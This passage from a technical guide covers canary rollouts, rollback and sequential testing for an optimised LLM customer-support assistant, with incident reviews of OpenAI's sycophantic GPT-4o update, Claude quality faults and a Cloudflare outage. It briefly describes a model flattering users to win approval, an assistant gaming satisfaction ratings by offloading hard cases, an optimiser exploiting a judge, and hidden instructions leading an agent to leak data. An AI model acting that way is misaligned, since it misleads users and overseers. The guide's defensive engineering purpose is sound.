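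How long a stage should last depends on the fault it is meant to catch. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a system at Google that needs at least five minutes of data, which can be enough to find a crash. It takes days to learn whether a customer whose request seemed resolved will come back angry. Google also strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries contaminate each other's results. An optimiser can easily produce candidates faster than they can be tested one by one, so the canary limits how often the support assistant can change.

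Lonkar requires every canary to have an explicit stopping condition and someone with the authority to stop it. In Davidovič and Beyer's system, one program changes the live service and another only observes it and returns a verdict. The support assistant should have the same separation, and the optimiser should control neither program. It makes sense to let many people stop a canary but only a few widen it, because a needless stop wastes a day, while widening one by mistake harms customers. The release plan should state in advance how much evidence each decision needs.

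### Assigning customers to a version

The simplest method is to assign each request to a version at random. For a support assistant, this could switch versions mid-conversation, so that the candidate promises a refund and the incumbent refuses it. Switching also makes the comparison less reliable. Google describes a client whose first request goes to the canary and second to the control group. The canary's reply may change the second request, so the control group's results partly reflect the candidate.

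Assigning whole sessions keeps each conversation on one version, but a customer who returns the next day may get the other, so assigning by customer is usually better. The system can combine each customer's account number with the name of the release, hash the result, and convert it to a number from 0 to 99. Customers with the number 0 get the candidate at the 1% stage, and those with 1 to 9 join them at the 10% stage. They all keep the candidate unless the release fails. Each release has a different name, so the first group changes each time.

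People who share a business account should all get the same version. Operators also have to account for customers who send several requests, as in the gate's test.

The rest of the customers provide the concurrent baseline. Google considers before-and-after comparisons risky because time is one of the biggest causes of variation. If the incumbent resolves 82% of requests at weekends and 78% on Mondays, a prompt released on Monday could seem 4 percentage points worse even if it performs just as well as the incumbent.

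Comparing a candidate with an incumbent that runs at the same time can still be unfair, because new processes can behave differently from old ones. For example, a candidate with an empty cache may look slow beside an incumbent that has been running for weeks. Davidovič and Beyer's system therefore takes account of whether a process has recently restarted. The support assistant's engineers can start a fresh copy of the incumbent at the same time as the candidate and compare the two.

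The two versions may also share systems. If the candidate overloads the refund database, both slow down and the difference between them stays small. Google therefore recommends absolute limits as well as a comparison. For the support assistant, one limit might be that no more than 1% of refund requests fail in either group.

### Why the optimiser must stop editing the candidate

If the optimiser rewrites the prompt partway through a rollout, the earlier results no longer describe the version in use. Lonkar treats every edited version as a new candidate, unless the developers have separately justified a method for learning in live service. The optimiser can keep working on another copy, but that copy has to repeat the process, starting at the gate.

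If the assistant writes notes to a memory that it later reads, its behaviour can change during the canary without anyone editing a file, so freezing the prompt may not be enough. The developers can either freeze the memory too, or keep a separate memory for each version and record every change.

Repeated attempts are another danger because Davidovič and Beyer's system learns what is normal from past releases. If someone keeps retrying a release after a real fault, the system eventually treats the fault as normal. They expect this risk to fall as people learn to investigate failures instead of retrying. An optimiser that resubmits automatically would keep retrying without investigating, so its resubmissions should not update the definition of normal.

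### Agents that act

Sending a candidate only a small share of traffic limits the damage from a bad answer much better than the damage from a bad action. An agent serving 1% of customers could still empty a shared database. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, that a hidden instruction in a document might lead a chatbot to write something misleading, but could lead an agent with tools to leak data or take an irreversible action.

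The limits on a canary should therefore cover more than traffic. Lonkar's list includes which users and tools the agent can reach, which data it can read, how many tool calls it can make, how long it can run, and how much it can spend. If the support assistant can issue at most 20 refunds a day of no more than £50 each, the canary cannot wrongly refund more than £1,000 a day. The software that runs the tools has to enforce these limits, because the model may ignore an instruction in the prompt, and the optimiser may have rewritten it.

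Lonkar's EGE framework moves each version through four states. A frozen version starts as a *candidate* and becomes *audit-passed* after meeting the statistical requirements and fixed rules, such as limits on permissions. It then runs under restrictions as a *canary*, and becomes *committed*, or permanent, only if it also meets criteria set before the canary began. If it fails as a canary, the incumbent replaces it, and operators then try to repair any damage.

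EGE also assigns each change to a risk tier before testing. The tier determines how far and how long the canary runs, who must approve it, and who may order a rollback.

| Tier | Lonkar's examples | Equivalent for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Wording, or the order of less important search results | A friendlier greeting |
| Medium | Memory retrieval, routing, multi-step workflows | New rules for choosing which team handles a complaint |
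| High | Sensitive data, external actions, financial workflows | Permission to issue refunds |

Sorting changes by the kind of edit does not work well for prompts. Adding "Approve refunds under £50 without asking" to a prompt changes only its wording, but it alters a financial workflow. For an agent with powerful tools, choosing the tier by what the agent could do if the edit went wrong is safer. Lonkar has not tested the tiers on a working agent.

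### What rollback restores and what it cannot

Restoring the old prompt restores the old behaviour only if everything else that the prompt depended on is also back in place. Engineers therefore need to save and restore five things together:

| Part | What can happen if rollback leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Some servers keep using a stored copy of the new one |
| Model | The old prompt runs on a model that nobody tested it with |
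| Retrieval index (the searchable store of documents) | The old search code can't read the new index |
| Tool definitions | The old prompt calls a tool that now has another name |
| Memory | The incumbent reads false notes that the candidate wrote |

Lonkar adds feature flags, routing settings and any steps needed to convert stored data back to its old format. He also recommends rehearsing the whole procedure, because an untested rollback may fail when customers are already affected.

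Memory is the hardest part to restore. Going back to a snapshot from before the canary removes the candidate's false notes, but also valid updates made since then, such as a customer's new address. If every entry records which version wrote it, engineers can review only the entries the candidate wrote.

A rollback cannot reverse a payment or unsend an email, and a deleted record may be gone for good. Operators can sometimes take a compensating action, such as asking the customer to return the money. Making the original action reversible is better, for instance by holding payments for an hour or hiding records for a month before deleting them. Lonkar recommends identifying, before the canary starts, the actions that remain irreversible and putting stricter controls on them. For the support assistant, a person could approve each of these actions.

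In *ICAN-DEPLOY*, Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) tested rollback on a simulated robot arm. A robot's safety certificate may refer to a hash of its software, and an ordinary canary changes that hash. The researchers therefore hashed the names of the robot's skills but not their version numbers. The hash stayed the same through all 100 canary cycles, while the hash of a comparison system that included version numbers changed in every cycle.

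Qin and colleagues recognise that this result follows almost directly from what they chose to include in the hash. The robot's behaviour could still have changed, since a new version of a grasping skill could use much more force without changing the hash. A hidden gate would need a hash that changes in that case. Their crash test is more useful here. They made the monitoring software fail during 50 canaries, and the system returned to the old version every time. Without the code that handles such failures, the new version stayed active in all 50. An operator can run the same test on a support assistant by switching off its monitoring during a canary.

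### The objection that canaries test on users

A canary rollout exposes a first group of customers to a version that might be worse, mostly for the benefit of the company and its other customers. People in this group usually don't know they are in it. Their losses can be serious, especially if they are ill, in debt or unable to complain.

Releasing the prompt to everyone at once would expose far more people to the same fault, which is a good reason to stage a release but not a reason to make one. A candidate should enter a canary only if it has already passed a serious test and offers customers a real benefit. Replay and shadow runs should come first, because nobody should encounter a fault that the company could have found without exposing anyone. These runs still use people's private conversations, so they also raise a question of consent.

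The company could ask for volunteers. That respects customers' choices, but volunteers are often more confident and forgiving than other customers, so the results may not apply to everyone. A compromise is to tell all customers that the service tests new versions, let them opt out, and always offer a human. The results then exclude people who opt out, which is acceptable if few do.

Starting with low-risk requests, such as questions about delivery times, also reduces the harm a faulty candidate can do. However, it provides no evidence of how the candidate responds to vulnerable customers, who might then first encounter it at full release. They need their own later stage, in which a person checks each reply before it goes out.

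Google counts the errors that a canary causes against an "error budget", the amount of failure that a service can tolerate. This works well for a web page that someone can reload, but badly for a lost refund, because good service to other customers doesn't compensate the person who lost the money. The company should plan to find the customers whom a failed canary harmed and put things right for them.

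## When canary data justify widening, holding or rolling back

On the first day of its canary, the support assistant's new prompt handles about 1,000 requests, or 1% of the total. Anyone deciding whether to widen the canary needs to know which faults 1,000 requests could have revealed.

### What a small canary can catch

Suppose the new prompt resolves 78% of requests instead of 80%. The operators can't pair live requests as the gate holder paired hidden cases, because each customer gets only one version. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level, each group therefore needs

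n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 0.02² ≈ 6,500 requests.

At 1% of traffic, that takes six and a half days. If all the other customers serve as the baseline, instead of a group the same size as the canary, about 3,400 canary requests are enough.

Rare failures take much longer to find. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 requests, the chance of seeing none in n requests is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about 30,000 requests. A single failure shows that the canary is worse only if the incumbent never fails that way. If the incumbent already does so once in 10,000 requests, the operators have to detect a rise in the rate. Detecting a doubling takes about 235,000 requests per group, which would produce about 24 failures in the incumbent group and 47 in the canary group.

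| Fault | Requests needed | At 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed requests rise from 1% to 5% | 280 per group | 7 hours | 40 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Resolved requests fall from 80% to 78% | 6,500 per group | 6.5 days | 16 hours | 3 hours |
| A new failure occurs once in 10,000 requests | 30,000 in the canary | 30 days | 3 days | 14 hours |
| An existing failure goes from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 per group | 235 days | 24 days | 5 days |

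One day at 1% of traffic will probably catch a prompt that breaks a tool or lowers the share of requests resolved by at least 5 percentage points. It will usually miss a 2-point drop, and it gives almost no information about rare harm. If a fault appears in none of the first 1,000 requests, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, the fault would affect 300 customers a day after full release.

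Sending the canary a larger share of traffic gives the same answer sooner without exposing more requests in total. But a 16-hour canary at 10% of traffic would miss the weekend and any complaints that arrive later.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests serving a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. That would give this support assistant 5,000 to 20,000 requests, roughly enough to detect a 2-point fall. A service with 1,000 requests a day would collect only 50 to 200, and even with 200 it could reliably detect only a fall of about 12 points or more.

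### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if someone runs it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. Engineers watching a dashboard rarely test this way. The measured difference between two equally good versions fluctuates by chance as data arrive, so each extra look is another chance for a false alarm. With five evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%.

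Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) had seen developers at Netflix repeatedly run fixed-sample tests to catch faults early. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, they simulated the extreme case of this practice, testing after every new pair of measurements. Both groups of measurements came from the same distribution, so every alarm was false. In 100 runs of up to 5,000 pairs, two standard fixed-sample tests raised 64 and 57 false alarms, while the researchers' sequential test raised none.

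False alarms waste engineers' time and lead them to ignore later alarms. Repeatedly checking for improvement is more dangerous, because an operator who widens the canary the first time the candidate looks significantly better will release many prompts that are no better than the ones they replace.

The simplest remedy is to plan a fixed number of looks at the data and use a group sequential test, which divides the permitted risk of a false alarm among them. In one common design with five looks, an alarm requires a p-value below about 0.016 at any look, and the maximum sample rises by about 23%, from 6,500 to 8,000 requests per group. Spotify uses such tests, and its *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* bases the choice of method on whether data arrive in batches or continuously, and whether the experimenters can estimate the maximum sample size.

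For continuous monitoring, statisticians use confidence sequences. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one chosen sample size. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Operators can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop as soon as the interval for the difference excludes zero.

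One way to build such a sequence is to spread the error probability α over all sample sizes, much as EGE spreads its risk over candidates. Sample size n gets a share 6α/(π²n²), and the shares add up to α. For the proportion of measurements below any given value, the margin of error is then

√(ln(π²n²/(3α))/(2n)), compared with √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) for a single look.

With 1,000 measurements and α = 0.05, the margin is 9.5 percentage points for repeated looks and 4.3 for a single look. Lindon and colleagues use a tighter formula that lowers the repeated-look margin to 8.7 points. That is still about twice the single-look margin, and matching it would take about four times as much data.

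### Sequential tests at Netflix

Lindon and colleagues compare whole distributions instead of averages. One of their measures is the delay between a viewer pressing play and the video starting. A release could lengthen the longest delays without changing the average, which would hurt viewers with slow connections most.

The test puts a confidence sequence around each version's distribution of delays. It reports a regression as soon as the sequences show that delays above some length have become more common. It accepts the release once they show that any such increase is smaller than a tolerance the developers chose. Without this second rule, the test of a harmless release might never end. For events such as successful video starts, the same method compares the times between consecutive events.

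In one canary, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug prevented videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's fixed-sample tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

Netflix's own researchers reported these two successes, but not how many regressions the method missed. Netflix also has far more traffic than the support assistant. At 1%, the assistant's canary receives about one request every 86 seconds, so no method could detect a fault in 11 seconds. The method is also poorly suited to yes-or-no outcomes. By its formula, even a 50% chance of detecting a fall in the resolution rate from 80% to 78% would require about 82,000 requests per group. A sequential test designed for such outcomes can detect the same fall with roughly twice the 6,500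 requests per group that a fixed-sample test needs.

Complaints need a different test because they arrive irregularly. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) compares the share of events from each group. If 1% of requests go to the candidate and it is no worse than the incumbent, about 1% of complaints should come from its customers, at both busy and quiet times. Engineers at Netflix compared successful starts in the two groups, stopped a canary as a result, and found a serious bug before the global release.

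*Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2025) presents a test for events such as support calls and crashes. The test limits the risk of a false alarm over the whole experiment and will eventually detect any lasting difference in average rates. For rare failures at 1% of traffic, detection could take most of a year.

### Kayenta and combined scores

Kayenta, which grew out of Netflix's internal canary system, automates the comparison of a canary with its baseline. Google and Netflix open-sourced it in April 2018 (SiliconANGLE, 2018). *Introducing Kayenta*, by Kaul and Phillips, describes sending about 1% of traffic to the canary and comparing it with a freshly started copy of the current version. Kayenta tests each metric separately and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. A high score leads to promotion, a low score leads to rollback, and a marginal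 score can be referred to a person.

Spinnaker's current default method, described in *How canary judgment works*, flags a metric only if a 98% confidence interval for the difference between canary and baseline lies outside a tolerance band around zero and the change exceeds any limit that the operators set. Each metric group's score is the percentage of its metrics that pass, and the overall score is a weighted average of the group scores. If a metric marked as critical gets worse by more than its limit, the overall score drops to zero.

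As at the gate, averaging can hide the fault that matters most. Suppose the support assistant's operators put ten metrics in one group and only the share of requests resolved gets worse, giving a score of 90. An example configuration for Argo Rollouts, a release tool that can run Kayenta as one of its checks, sets the pass mark at 90, so the prompt would pass. The operators should therefore mark the share of requests resolved as a critical metric.

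A metric also passes if its data are too noisy to show a difference. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23% and still pass, although the limit is 20%. So a pass doesn't rule out a large loss. By default, Kayenta also leaves a metric with no data out of its group's score, unless operators have marked the metric as required.

Netflix has since added more specialised canaries. By 2022 it was using sequential tests to check releases of its viewing apps. *The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026) describes another system, which tests changes to catalogue data on production traffic and finds faults in under 10 minutes. Its main signal is how many viewers start a video. According to sysdesign-wiki's *behavioral metric over technical metric*, Netflix found this more reliable than response times or error rates, because a wrong catalogue entry can be served quickly without causing an error.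 A support assistant can also give a wrong answer quickly without causing an error.

### Choosing live measures

Operators of a language-model component need measures of whether people got what they came for. Each of the obvious ones has a weakness:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion, checked against company records | Refunds that the assistant promised but never issued | Misses bad advice, which leaves no record |
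| Escalation to a human | Requests that the prompt can no longer handle | Looks better if the prompt keeps customers it should hand over |
| Corrections by customers or staff | Wrong answers that someone noticed | Misses the ones that nobody noticed |
| Complaints | Serious failures | Arrive late and in small numbers |
| Cost per resolved request | Needless tool calls and long conversations | Looks better if the assistant wrongly marks requests as resolved |
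| Human review of a sample | Wrong answers that customers believed | Covers few replies |
| Live model judge | Poor replies to new kinds of request | Can repeat the development judge's errors |

For agents with tools, Qi and colleagues also suggest rolling back after alerts about leaked data or an abnormal pattern of tool calls.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its support agents. Each version of its card-delivery agent started at 1% of traffic. The company tracked errors, escalations, the share of customers served without a human, and customers' ratings straight after the conversation. Versions that failed fewer offline checks tended to earn better ratings, and the best scored 37 points higher than the original.

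This is encouraging evidence for offline testing, but the versions differed greatly. The original version could only search a knowledge base and pass customers to a human, while later ones could track and replace cards. The company also dropped weak versions before launch and reported its main results without group sizes or margins of error. These results don't show that the same measures would detect a 2-point loss.

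Using a model judge to score live traffic adds little evidence if it shares the development judge's errors. The lenient judge from the earlier example would report the same false 6-point gain on live traffic. The judge could still reveal that the candidate does badly on new kinds of request, but not that the optimiser has exploited the judge.

Adding a second judge may not help, because two judges that agree almost perfectly will make mostly the same mistakes. At Nubank, judges with optimised prompts matched the analysts' labels on 73% to 89% of held-out cases, depending on the task. On one task, agreement between two models with the same prompt was κ = 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Gupta and colleagues report accuracy on that task only for a smaller model, which was right 82% of the time.

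Checks against records avoid this problem. Răduță and colleagues describe software that looks for each extracted value in the source document and checks that invoice lines add up to the total, without using a language model. The support assistant's operators can compare every refund amount in a reply with the customer's order. If no record can show whether an answer is correct, people can review a random sample of replies without knowing which version wrote each one. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% correct takes about 430 replies from each version.

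Satisfaction ratings can reward a worse answer. A customer who asks for a refund outside the returns period will probably be happier with a false promise than with a correct refusal, and will give the rating before finding out that the promise was false. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 involved a similar gap between what users liked and what served them.

Gupta and colleagues point out that an assistant can also raise its ratings by handing hard cases and frustrated customers to humans. Suppose it satisfies 90% of 800 customers with easy requests and 40% of 200 customers with hard ones. Its overall satisfaction rate is 80%. If it hands over all 200 hard requests, the rate rises to 90% even though its answers haven't improved. Operators should therefore read ratings alongside the escalation rate, and include customers who were handed to a human in those ratings.

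### Late, temporary and misattributed effects

A request that seemed resolved on Monday may return on Wednesday. If the operators count it as a success on Monday and revise that later, the outcome they are testing changes during the test. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* warns that repeated measurements of the same person can raise the false-alarm rate even in a sequential test. A simple solution is to count each request once, after the same fixed follow-up period for both versions. If the period is two days, the operators count Tuesday's requests on Thursday.

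Some effects of a new prompt fade over time, while others grow as customers adapt to it. A new greeting may at first please returning customers because it is new, or confuse them because they expected the old one. The operators can check for fading effects by comparing each customer's first conversation with the candidate to their later ones, and by separately examining customers who never used the incumbent.

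After full release, the company can keep 1% of customers on the incumbent for another two weeks to watch for both kinds of change. That gives about 14,000 requests, enough to detect a lasting difference of about 1 point. However, those customers wait longer for any improvement.

A small canary gives small groups of customers little protection. If vulnerable customers send 2% of requests, a 1% canary reaches only 20 of their requests a day. Detecting a fall in safe handling from 90% to 80% takes about 200 requests per group, or ten days, while detecting a fall to 88% takes about 3,800, or more than six months. This is another reason to give these customers the separate, supervised stage described earlier.

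A canary can also fail because of faults that predate the candidate. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a firmware rollout that stopped automatically after six days because too many machines had restarted badly. Those machines had already been stuck for hours, and the update's restart only exposed the problem. Engineers changed the check to exclude machines that were unhealthy before the update and finished the rollout nine days later.

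The correction was reasonable, but a team that is allowed to redefine a failed check under pressure can also explain away a real fault. It is safer to define the exclusion beforehand and apply it to both groups. For the support assistant, this would exclude complaints about conversations that began before the canary. Random assignment should balance these old complaints between the groups on average, but a few extra complaints in a small canary could still trigger an alarm.

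### Rules fixed in advance

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested preset rules on conventional prediction models that need retraining as their data change. A retrained model first serves 20% of cases, then all of them, while the old one makes predictions in the background for comparison. The system rolls back if the new model's accuracy falls too far below the old one's, or if the true outcomes don't arrive before a deadline. To become permanent, the new model must also achieve

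(w − l)/√(w + l) ≥ 1,

where w and l are its wins and losses against the old model, counted case by case as at the gate. If the evidence falls short, the old model stays. The threshold is lenient, since about 16% of models that were no better would pass it by luck.

Removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 data streams when the penalty for retraining was no greater than for one wrong prediction. With the default settings, the canary's two stages add 3,700 cases to an update cycle of about 6,400, which delays useful updates. This preprint did not test language models, and its scoring weighted every wrong prediction equally, so preventing a rare disaster counted no more than preventing a minor error. Still, a slow canary can do harm when the incumbent is failing, for instance if it can't answer questions about a product recall.

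Sadeghian and colleagues also make the next step depend on the cause of a rollback. Corrupted input data block all retraining until the data have been clean for a while or a maximum wait expires. After a rollback for poor accuracy, the wait is shorter and can end early if the old model declines severely. Similarly, if an outage of the refund service caused the support assistant's rollback, developers could retry the same prompt once the service recovers, but they would need a new candidate if wrong answers were the cause.

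For the release plan described earlier, the operators might write the rules below before the canary starts. The prompt spends one day at 1%, four at 10% and three at 50%. A request counts as resolved if the customer does not return with the same problem within two days. The operators run sequential tests for failures throughout, but decide on widening only at the end of a stage. A hold keeps the canary at its current size for up to three more days and ends with one final look at the data. The 10% and 50% stages use 97.5% intervals, so that the two possible looks have a combined error risk of at most 5%.

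| When | Widen | Hold | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time | Never early | Monitoring data are missing for up to an hour | One credible report of serious harm, such as exposing another customer's data; a sequential test finds more failures; over 1% of refund requests fail in either group; or data are missing for longer than an hour |
| After one day at 1% | At least 1,000 requests, no alarm, and no serious error in 200 replies that people reviewed | Too few requests or reviews | Reviewers find a serious error |
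| After four days at 10% | The intervals rule out a loss of more than 1 point in resolved requests, and of more than 5 points in safe handling of vulnerable customers | Either interval includes its limit, and neither lies wholly beyond it | Either interval lies wholly beyond its limit |
| After three days at 50% | The whole interval for the gain in resolved requests is above 2 points | The interval includes 2 points | The whole interval is below 2 points |
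| End of a hold | The stage's condition for widening is now met | No second hold | Anything else |

The 5-point limit for vulnerable customers is looser than the gate's 1-point limit because the canary receives only about 800 of their requests in four days at 10%. Satisfaction ratings can prompt an investigation but cannot justify widening. Lonkar recommends recording the hashes of both versions, the start and end times, the number of requests, the metrics, any alerts, and the reason for any rollback, so someone can later check whether the operators followed their own rules.

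Suppose the prompt truly resolves 78% of requests. After four days at 10%, the operators would have final results for about 20,000 canary requests and 180,000 others. The measured change would be about −2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to −1.3, so they would roll back. By then, the prompt would have left about 820 extra requests unresolved, compared with 2,000 a day after a full release.

A prompt with a true resolution rate of 80.6% would probably pass the 10% stage, because its interval would rule out a 1-point loss. At the 50% stage, the interval for its gain would run from about 0 to 1.2 points. The operators would roll it back, even though it is probably slightly better, because the company had decided beforehand that a gain below 2 points was not worth the risk of rare faults that a week-long canary cannot detect.

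## What tests and staged releases caught and missed in real incidents

The support assistant's canary rules only work if operators measure whatever goes wrong. In several real releases, a company tested a change, in some cases tried it on a small group, and still released a faulty version to everyone, usually because none of its measures covered the fault. Most of the evidence comes from reports by the companies themselves, which know best what happened but also choose what to publish.

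### OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

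OpenAI also tested the combined model before release:

| Check | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good results, including on behaviour, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | No result published for this update; the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users |
| Small A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version, judging by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage |
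| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

A few experts were uneasy about the model, but it had good scores and test users liked it. OpenAI decided to release it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem from user feedback and internal signals. Engineers changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty version for three to five days.

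The A/B test could not protect against sycophancy because it measured approval. Training had rewarded the model for answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test counted thumbs-ups, so a good result was weak evidence that the model was not sycophantic. Users also rated the answers too early for the ratings to reflect any later regret, and *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* acknowledges that OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback.

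OpenAI does not explain why two days of monitoring revealed what the A/B test had missed. One likely reason is that once everyone had the new version, people could compare their experiences in public, whereas a small test group may just have found ChatGPT a little friendlier.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers. That seems fair in hindsight, but the testers' warning was vague, and a rule that stops a release over any vague unease would stop many good ones too. It would be better to delay the release long enough to turn the warning into a test. For sycophancy, developers could ask the same question on behalf of two users with opposite opinions and count how often the model agrees with both.

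OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It would also treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. For some releases, it planned an "alpha" stage in which volunteers would give direct feedback.

### Three faults behind Claude in August 2025

A few months later, some of Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers for weeks, although nobody had released a new version of them. The faults were in the software that runs the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

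| Fault | Effect | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some short requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for very long ones, which gave worse replies | 5 August | Fix deployed on 4 September; reached the last platform by 18 September |
| Output corruption | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and obvious syntax errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
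| Compiler bug | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and two days later the hourly share peaked at 16%. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server during this period. The routing was also "sticky", so someone who reached a wrong server was likely to stay there. Average quality could therefore look almost normal while some people repeatedly got bad answers.

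Anthropic ordinarily runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and deploys to small canary groups first. The postmortem doesn't include the canary results, but judging by the support assistant's figures, a small group could miss a fault like the routing error. If a fault cuts the resolution rate from 80% to 40% on 0.8% of requests, the overall rate falls by about 0.3 points, and detecting that drop takes about 245,000 requests per group. If the fault affects 16% of requests, about 700 per group are enough. However, the routing error reached 16% only after the load-balancing change, and a canary that compares two versions of a model would not test load balancing.

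The benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a stray character may notice the error and fix it, so the final program still passes and the score is the same, even though the user waited longer and paid for more tokens.

The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. To choose the next token, the software first finds the most probable ones, and this work was split across chips that calculated at two levels of numerical precision. Sometimes the calculations ranked different tokens first, and the top token was lost. Engineers had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug in a shortcut for finding the top tokens. The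 shortcut failed only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late that month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Three overlapping faults on different platforms had produced contradictory reports, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 12 September that mitigations were in place for each fault, although the routing fix was still rolling out to some platforms.

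Anthropic then developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. It added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient.

The support assistant's operators could likewise rerun a fixed set of cases through the live service every day, even when the prompt hasn't changed. A fault in the model provider's servers would probably affect the candidate and the incumbent equally, so a canary comparison would show no difference even though both groups of customers were getting worse answers.

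### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic received another run of complaints in March and April 2026, this time about Claude Code alone. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes them to three unrelated product changes, none of which altered the model weights. These cases are closer to prompt and harness optimisation than the 2025 faults were, because Anthropic had changed the instructions and the program around the model.

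On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting too long for replies. According to The Decoder, internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter delays. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. The tests had detected a loss of quality, and Anthropic accepted it. Either the tests understated the loss or the company misjudged how much quality its users would give up for speed. Setting a limit on quality loss beforehand, with some evidence of what users valued, would have made the second mistake less likely.

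The change of 26 March was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, a bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive, according to Anthropic's explanation quoted in Willison (2026). The bug passed code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle, according to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*. Engineers fixed it on 10 April. More test cases would not have helped if they all started new sessions, so a hidden set for the support assistant would need some cases in which customers return after more than an hour.

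On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100. devtake reports that internal tests looked fine. After users complained, engineers ran ablation tests, which remove one part of a system to measure its effect, and found that the instruction had reduced quality by 3% on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. Anthropic says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it in an older prompt might have shown less harm.

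A loss this small is easy to miss. If the 3% loss means 3 percentage points, and the two prompts disagree on 15% of cases, the gate holder would need about 1,300 paired cases for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 300 cases, the chance would be about 27%.

In early March, Anthropic began investigating problems that users had reported, but at first neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced them. The company promised stricter quality controls, according to The Decoder.

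### Cloudflare's feature file

Cloudflare routes and protects traffic for other companies' websites. On 18 November 2025, one of its automatically generated files stopped much of that traffic. The file lists the features of a request that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether the request came from a bot. A database query built a new version every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each one to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new attacks (Cloudflare, 2025).

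At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare engineers changed a database's permissions, which made a second database visible. The query did not specify a database, so it started returning duplicate rows from the second one. The number of features, normally about 60, exceeded the 200 for which Cloudflare's newer traffic software had reserved memory. The software crashed, and visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites saw error pages.

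Its older traffic software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots blocked many real visitors. A monitor that counted only crashes and error pages would have missed this failure, though it would have caught the first one.

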